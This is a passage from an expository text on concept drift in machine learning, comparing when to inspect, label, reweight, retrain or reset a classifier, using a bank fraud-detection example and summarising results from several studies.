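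*A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) states that P(y|x) commonly changes when P(x) does, because the inputs being conditioned on have changed. That reason isn't enough, since P(y|x) can stay the same for every input while the mix of inputs changes. If the statement is still true in practice, a change in the inputs is a good reason to look for real drift and a reason to distrust an estimate that assumes there is none.

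### What retraining experiments found

In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder tested whether better and earlier alarms lead to fewer mistakes. They generated 500 streams of each of four artificial types. Each stream had 1,000 examples and one abrupt real drift near the middle. They tested all 36 combinations of the four stream types, three classifiers and three detectors. The classifiers kept learning throughout, and each alarm reset the classifier to its untrained state.

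| As this increased | Error rose | Error fell | No clear relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 26 | 2 | 8 |
| Distance between the drift and the first alarm | 23 | 3 | 10 |
| Correct alarms | 12 | 2 | 15 |

(The last row covers only the 29 combinations that they could test.)

Timely detection usually helped, but the benefit depended on how severe the drift was. On Sine, where the labels flip, detecting the drift clearly reduced the error. On SEA, where the boundary moves only a little, classifiers whose detector caught the drift did worse than those whose detector missed it. Vaquet and Hinder attribute this mainly to false alarms, since repeated resets do more harm than good when the drift is mild. Even a perfect detector did no better on SEA than no detector.

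These are correlations, and some of the influence may run the other way, because a detector that monitors errors will raise more alarms on a stream where the classifier is already doing badly. Still, the results support adding a term for harm to the break-even calculation. They are weaker evidence about whether to act early on virtual drift, because the streams contained only abrupt real drift and the labels arrived immediately. A reset could be even more wasteful after virtual drift, when most of what the classifier has learned is still valid.

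*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, by Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, includes a stream with pure virtual drift. The inputs move along a fixed, curved boundary and return to their starting point every 15 batches. A random forest that was never retrained was 90% accurate. With ADWIN as the trigger, the forest was retrained about 32 times and was 88% accurate. With the best schedule in hindsight, it was retrained about twice and was 92% accurate. Each retraining used only the latest batch, so the new model had little training data from the regions to which the inputs were about to return. The first premise of the delayed-cost argument fails on this stream because the drift keeps reversing.

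In another version, the labelled data moved in the same way, but the inputs that needed predictions stayed in one place. The forest that was never retrained was 100% accurate, compared with 93% with ADWIN and 85% with the Drift Detection Method. But on a stream with both real and virtual drift, retraining with ADWIN raised accuracy from 48% to 76%.

Methods designed to cope with drift can also fail to help. Nguyen and colleagues tried a version of TabPFN that its developers had trained on evolving data, but all the harmful shifts remained harmful, and results on three datasets became measurably worse. They conclude that a detector should come before any adaptation, partly to catch cases where the adaptation itself makes results worse.

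### Putting a price on retraining

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, measure the cost of retraining in terms of the errors it would have to prevent. If retraining costs c, each error costs e and the model makes N predictions per period, the ratio is

α = c / (eN).

For the bank, α = 1,000 / (5 × 10,000) = 0.02, so a fix costs as much as two extra percentage points of error for one week. If the drift continues, the early fix lowers the error by 1 point in week 3 and 1.25 points in week 4, and by then has saved more than it cost. But c should include more than computing time. Regol and colleagues also count the work of collecting and cleaning data, the experts who deploy the model, and the risk that comes with any new model.

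They add up the costs over T periods as

total cost = eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates).

They also prove that the best schedule retrains at most T − √(α/L) times, where L is the most that using training data that is one period newer can change the error. If α is 0.9, L is 0.01 and T is 10, the limit is about 0.5, so the model should never be retrained. With the bank's α of 0.02 instead, the limit is eight retrainings in ten weeks, which doesn't help the bank decide when to act.

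In Regol and colleagues' experiment on electricity prices, the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times on average when the retraining cost was low (α = 0.1) and never when it was high (α = 0.9). ADWIN, at its stricter setting, retrained once on average in both cases because it doesn't take cost into account. Regol and colleagues' method forecasts the errors of current and future models from how the performance of earlier models declined. It retrained 2.5 times in the first case and 0.1 times in the second, and had the lowest total cost of the practical methods on six of seven datasets. Because it learns from past declines, it may forecast poorly the first time a group like C starts to grow.

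### Inspecting, labelling and retraining

The 12% threshold compares only two choices, a fix in week 1 and a fix in week 9. The bank could also wait one more week and count group C again. If C is still growing, the bank starts the fix then, and the delay costs it 100 errors, or 500 units. If the growth has stopped, it saves the 1,000 units. Supposing that the second count settles the matter, retraining at once is better than waiting a week only if

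500p > 1,000(1 − p), which means that p must exceed 67%.

Delayed costs can be a strong reason not to wait for the error monitor, even when they don't justify retraining on the first alarm.

The case for early inspection is much stronger, because it takes a few hours of an analyst's time and doesn't change the classifier. The analyst can check where the inputs are moving, estimate the coming error and look for faults in the data. Leest and colleagues point out that a data fault calls for repairing the pipeline, while a change in the population may call for retraining. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* notes that a change in the inputs needn't call for retraining if the model is close to the best possible one, but may show that the bank needs a different kind of model.

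Early labelling costs more, but without it an early fix may not work. Of the 1,000 payments that the bank labels at random in week 1, only about 20 come from group C. By week 9, the bank has labelled 540 payments from C in total. A model retrained in week 1 would have learned almost nothing new about C. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis observe that if only the inputs to be predicted have moved and the labelled data are the same, retraining produces the same model. The bank could instead have its investigators label all 200 of the first week's payments in C. At 1 unit per label, this would cost a fifth as much as a fix. The labels would measure the error on C to within about 6 percentage points, show whether the answers there had changed, and supply the missing training examples.

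Some systems retrain without first confirming that accuracy has fallen. *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) describes a system with six drift detectors, one of which tracks the classifier's performance. The system retrains all its models if at least three of the other five report drift, even if measured performance hasn't changed. This avoids waiting for late labels, but the vote doesn't account for how many errors the drift is likely to cause. In Oda's test, retraining after a virtual drift used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

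Retraining at once makes more sense when a week's delay would cost more. If the bank expected C to reach 20% of payments by week 3, waiting a week would lead to 500 errors, costing 2,500 units, and the threshold for retraining at once would fall from 67% to 29%. The bank would still need enough labelled payments from C to train on.

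## Choosing a response

The bank must choose how much of the old classifier and its training data to keep. The old labels are still correct after virtual drift, but real drift makes some of them wrong, and a classifier trained on those learns the wrong answers. The bank's options range from leaving the classifier alone to discarding it and starting again. The main drawback of the more drastic options is that they discard more of the old classifier and data.

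### Keeping the model and watching

When inputs drift towards those the classifier already handles well, as in the move from group A to group B, the response that needs the fewest resources is suitable. Awad and Sengar point out that such a drift is still worth detecting because it helps people understand how their data are changing. The bank also has to stop the same alarm from repeating, which Oda's monitor does by using the data from after the drift as its new reference window.

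A reference window that moves with the stream can hide a slow drift, such as the shop's rising payments, so the bank should also keep comparing new inputs with the original training data. Watching also fails when labels are late, because the bank can't see a change in the answers until the labels arrive.

### Labelling payments from the changed region

Labels from the changed region are useful whatever the diagnosis, because the bank can use them both to check the classifier and to train it. Labelling 200 payments from group C would triple the number of examples from C without removing any from the other groups.

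As before, the bank has to pick these payments at random within the group. If it instead took 200 payments that customers had disputed, most would be fraudulent. The training data would appear to contain real drift that had not happened in the stream, and a classifier trained on it would overestimate the risk in C.

### Adding new data to the old

Suppose the bank has 10,000 old labelled payments, 1,000 of them from abroad with a fraud rate of 5%, and now gets labels for 1,000 new ones. If the only change is that customers travel more, 400 of the new payments are foreign and their fraud rate is still 5%. An estimate of that rate from the 400 new foreign payments is typically off by 1.1 percentage points, and one from all 1,400 foreign payments by 0.6. If the bank retrained from scratch on only the new payments, it would discard most of its evidence about foreign payments, even though that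 evidence is still correct.

If criminals have targeted foreign payments instead, 17 of the 100 new foreign payments are fraudulent. Adding the old ones gives 67 frauds in 1,100 payments, or 6.1%, when the true rate is now 17%. The combined estimate is therefore off by about 11 points, while an estimate from the 100 new payments alone is typically off by 3.8. The bank would need 1,000 new payments to bring the combined estimate to 11%, halfway between the old rate and the new one.

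Adding data therefore suits virtual drift but is usually harmful after real drift, although there were exceptions on real streams in the earlier experiments with mixed training windows. Real drift in one region doesn't invalidate the rest of the data, so the bank can drop the 1,000 old foreign payments and keep the 9,000 domestic ones.

### Retraining with importance weights

A classifier that can represent the true boundary can use the combined data as they are. One that can't has to compromise, and the mix of inputs in the training data determines where it makes its mistakes. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, analysed a remedy that weights each old example by how much more common its input has become. The learning method then picks the classifier h that minimizes

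(1/n) Σ w(x_i) L(h(x_i), y_i),

where L is the loss on one example, such as 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Calculating the weights takes new inputs but no new labels, so the bank can retrain before the first labels from after the drift arrive.

In the XOR pattern, suppose that 99% of the old points are in the left half of the square and 90% of the new ones are in the right half. The best straight line for the unweighted old data fits the left half and misclassifies 90% of the new points. Weighting gives each old point on the right a weight of 90 and each one on the left a weight of about 0.1. The best line then fits the right half and misclassifies 10% of the new points.

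Shimodaira showed that with very large samples these weights are the best choice if the model class doesn't contain the truth, while equal weights are best if it does. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that in many problems where the model class contains the truth, unweighted training needs fewer examples than weighted training. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) cites a similar result for nearest neighbours, which can learn at the best possible rate without weights. An operator with a flexible classifier and plenty of data may therefore not need the weights. But *Adapting to Continuous Covariate Shift via Online Density Ratio Estimation* (2023) points out that with limited data one has to keep the model simple to avoid fitting noise, and a simple model often can't represent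 the truth.

The price of weighting is variance. If a few examples count for much more than the others, the result depends heavily on those few. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

Suppose group C grows from 1% to 20% of payments and the other groups shrink in proportion. Each of the 100 old payments from C then gets a weight of 20, and each of the other 9,900 gets 0.81. The weights add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 46,500, so n_eff is about 2,150. If results vary equally in every group, a weighted average over the 10,000 old payments is about as precise as a plain average over 2,150 new ones. The old payments are less useful than those 2,150 for learning about C, because they include only 100 payments from C, whatever their weight, and the new ones would include about 430.

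Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 is a compromise. With a power of 0.5, the effective sample size rises to about 8,700, but C then makes up only 4.8% of the total weight instead of 20%. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, tested such compromises on models that predict a number. In their simulations, they fitted linear models to a curved relationship using 50 to 200 examples. Unweighted training did particularly well when the examples were few and noisy, and stronger weighting became more competitive as the noise fell. Their method fits models with a range of powers and averages them. When they trained models of birth weight on US records from 2016 and tested them on records from 2024, this method had the smallest average gap to the best method at every sample size they report.

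Reweighting old examples works badly when real and virtual drift occur together. If foreign payments grow from 10% to 40% of the stream while their fraud rate rises from 5% to 17%, each old foreign payment gets a weight of 4, which quadruples the influence of the outdated labels. Reweighting also can't supply examples of payments from a new app, and it has no effect unless the bank retrains the classifier. In Oda's experiment, reweighting after every alarm had the same accuracy on every stream as never adapting, because it didn't change the deployed model.

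### When the inputs keep moving

One set of weights soon goes out of date if the drift continues. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues developed ACCOUS for this case. The method starts with labelled old data and then receives only unlabelled inputs, a few at a time. A batch of five inputs, for example, is too small to estimate the weights well, but older inputs may come from a mix that no longer exists. ACCOUS therefore runs several estimators, each on a different stretch of history, and gives more influence to those that have performed well. It then retrains the classifier on the old labelled data with the latest weights.

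The extra error from having to track a changing input distribution has a proven bound. When the drift isn't very slow, the bound is proportional to (V/T)^(1/3), apart from logarithmic factors, where T is the number of rounds and V is the total distance the distribution moves between consecutive rounds. Halving the speed of the drift then lowers the bound by about a fifth.

In the experiments, they mixed two input distributions in changing proportions for 10,000 rounds, with five new inputs per round. These are the average error rates on three of their datasets:

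| Data and type of drift | Fixed classifier | Weights from the latest inputs only (KLIEP) | Weights from all past inputs | ACCOUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, slow | 39.6% | 37.9% | 37.4% | 35.9% |
| Diabetes, rapid switching | 40.9% | 43.0% | 42.1% | 39.1% |
| Breast cancer, slow | 10.3% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Breast cancer, rapid switching | 11.7% | 7.1% | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Images of digits, slow | 8.2% | 7.5% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
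| Images of digits, rapid switching | 11.3% | 11.5% | 13.4% | 10.3% |

When the mix switched rapidly, both simpler ways of estimating the weights did worse than the fixed classifier on two of the three datasets, so using poor weights can be worse than using none. The gains on the diabetes data are uncertain because results varied by several points between runs. ACCOUS also assumes that the weights have an upper limit, so it doesn't cover entirely new regions. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* drops this assumption, but for a single shift rather than a continuing one.

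*Source Component Shift Adaptation via Offline Decomposition and Online Mixing Approach* (2025) instead assumes that a stream combines several fixed sources in changing proportions, such as products from different factories. The method separates the sources using past data, then adjusts only the proportions as new data arrive. It reduced the total test loss by up to 67.4% compared with earlier methods. A change in the proportions can cause real drift if the recorded inputs don't show which factory made a product, because P(y|x) can then change, as it did for the palm trees when climate was missing from the inputs.

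*A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) updates a classifier from unlabelled inputs alone. In one artificial example, the two classes form crescents, and points increasingly arrive at opposite ends of the crescents. The unlabelled points moved the learned boundary, and the predictions stayed good. In a similar example with three classes, all the predictions became more certain over time. That certainty could be misplaced after a real drift, because unlabelled inputs can't show that the correct labels have changed.

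### Training on new data only

After a severe real drift, the old labels hurt the model more than they help, and the bank should train on new ones alone. It has to wait until it has enough of them, and it may need to train more than once. On the STAGGER stream, Oda found that retraining once, at the known time of the change, gave 84.6% accuracy, compared with 86.2% for retraining after every alarm.

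The choice of response also depends on whether old answers may become useful again. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, give the example of researchers who redefine a disease. The same symptoms then call for a different diagnosis, and a classifier may have to forget the old one. They also describe a recommendation system whose user wants different things in different moods. Keeping both sets of answers makes sense there, because the earlier mood may return.

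After virtual drift, training only on new data leads to forgetting. A neural network uses the same weights for all inputs, so adjusting them to fit current inputs can also change its predictions for other inputs. If the new data contains no examples from some region of the input space, training can't correct the errors this introduces there.

Suppose payments from group B stop for six months while the bank's classifier keeps learning, and its error on such payments rises from 2% to 30%. The prequential error doesn't reflect this rise because the stream contains no payments from B. When B returns and again makes up 39% of the stream, the overall error rises by 10.9 points, although there has been no real drift and the bank has seen such payments before.

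### An experiment on forgetting

Cossu and colleagues measured forgetting with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. In their virtual-drift stream, the task was always to tell odd digits from even ones, but the stream included only one odd and one even digit at a time, moving through five such pairs. In their real-drift stream, all ten digits appeared throughout, but the model had to learn five different tasks in turn, such as recognizing even digits and recognizing digits above 4.

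They compared four learners:

- an adaptive random forest, a set of decision trees with built-in drift detectors
- a plain neural network that kept training on whatever arrived
- the same network with experience replay, which stored 500 old images and mixed ten of them with every ten new ones
- the same network with AGEM, which uses stored examples to block updates that would make the network worse on them

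After each stage, the learners were tested on held-out images from every stage so far. The score was Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The figures are averages over ten runs, and "change" is how much the score on an earlier stage had risen or fallen since the learner finished that stage.

| Learner | Virtual drift: average score | Virtual drift: change | Real drift: average score | Real drift: change |
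|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience replay | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.27 | −0.85 |
| AGEM | 0.89 | −0.13 | 0.24 | −0.99 |
| Plain network | 0.46 | −0.77 | 0.24 | −1.00 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.40 | −0.83 | 0.24 | −1.06 |

On the current digits of the virtual-drift stream, the plain network did slightly better than replay or AGEM. An operator looking only at the prequential score would have chosen the plain network, even though it had lost most of what it had learned about earlier digit pairs.

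In the real-drift stream, a low score on earlier stages isn't a fault, because the earlier answers no longer apply. More importantly, replay made it hard for the network to learn the current task, because the stored images had labels that contradicted the new ones. AGEM did no better than the plain network.

The experiment may have made it easier for the neural networks to retain earlier learning than it would be in practice. Cossu and colleagues gave the networks the timing of each drift. They also reduced each image to 30 numbers with a method fitted to the whole collection, including digits that had yet to appear in the stream. But they replaced all the inputs at once, which is a harsher change than the slow growth of a group like C.

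An operator can check for forgetting by keeping labelled examples from every region of the input space and testing each updated classifier on them before using it. The stored labels are still correct after virtual drift, but after real drift the operator has to replace those in the affected regions before running the test.

### Resetting the classifier

A reset discards the classifier along with the old data, so the new one has to start learning from nothing. In 2021 Oliveira and colleagues designed a method, OGMMF-VRD, that was meant to reserve resets for severe real drift. It represents each class by one or more Gaussian components, the bell-shaped clusters described earlier. For each new labelled example, it takes these steps:

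1. If nearly all of the example's five nearest recent neighbours belong to other classes, the method treats the example as noise and doesn't learn from it.
2. Otherwise it moves and reshapes the nearest component of the same class, to keep up with mild real drift.
3. If the example is farther from the existing components than any before it, the method adds a component there, to cover the new region after virtual drift.
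4. If an error-based detector raises an alarm, the method collects a new batch of examples and retrains from scratch. While the batch is filling up, it can bring back the best of up to 20 earlier models.

On two artificial streams with only virtual drift, the method's accuracy was 82.7% and 85.8%. The best of three earlier methods designed for both kinds of drift reached 81.5% and 84.5%. But the Accuracy Weighted Ensemble, an older method that combines several classifiers and doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of drift, reached 85.0% and 87.0%. Across all ten datasets, the new method's accuracy did not differ significantly from that of this ensemble or the adaptive random forest. Oda later cited the method as one that addresses the distinction directly, but did not include it in the 2026 benchmark.

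Oliveira and colleagues removed parts of their method to see how much each contributed. On the two virtual-drift streams, removing the steps that add and adjust components lowered accuracy by only 0.3 and 0.6 points, while removing the reset lowered it by 27 and 40 points. These results are evidence against a rule of never resetting after virtual drift. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that starting again can be faster than adjusting if the new concept is easy to learn.

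Recovering from a reset was easy in this test, though, because a new model needed only 200 examples, labels arrived immediately, and each concept lasted 1,000 or 2,000 examples. The accuracy scores covered only current inputs, so they reflected what the model lost in a reset only if older inputs returned. At the bank, 200 random payments would take a month to label and contain about three frauds. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't deal with label delay and does poorly when one class is rare. On a dataset where a fifth of the examples belonged to the smaller class, the method found only 6% of that class.

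### From diagnosis to response

In mixed drift, the bank should label payments from the changed region, drop old labels only where the correct label has changed, and reweight the rest if its classifier is too simple to fit the true boundary.

In the undecidable case, which Oda's monitor marks as "incomparable", the bank needs labels for the new inputs. It should keep the old model and data, because they may still be valid if the old inputs return.

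| Diagnosis | Response | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual drift towards inputs the classifier handles well | Keep the model and watch | Small harmless changes add up |
| Virtual drift towards a weak region | Label examples there and add them to the old data; use weights if the model is too simple | A few old examples dominate the weighted result |
| Virtual drift into a new region | Label examples there and keep the old data | Weights can't replace missing examples |
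| Mild or local real drift | Replace old labels in the affected region and keep the rest | Outdated labels remain in the training data |
| Severe real drift | Train on new data only, or reset; store the old model | Too few new labels, or the old concept returns |
| Mixed drift | Label the changed region, drop outdated labels, then reweight the rest if needed | Weights increase the influence of outdated labels |
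| Undecidable | Collect labels from the new inputs; store the old model and data | The bank mistakes missing evidence for unchanged answers |
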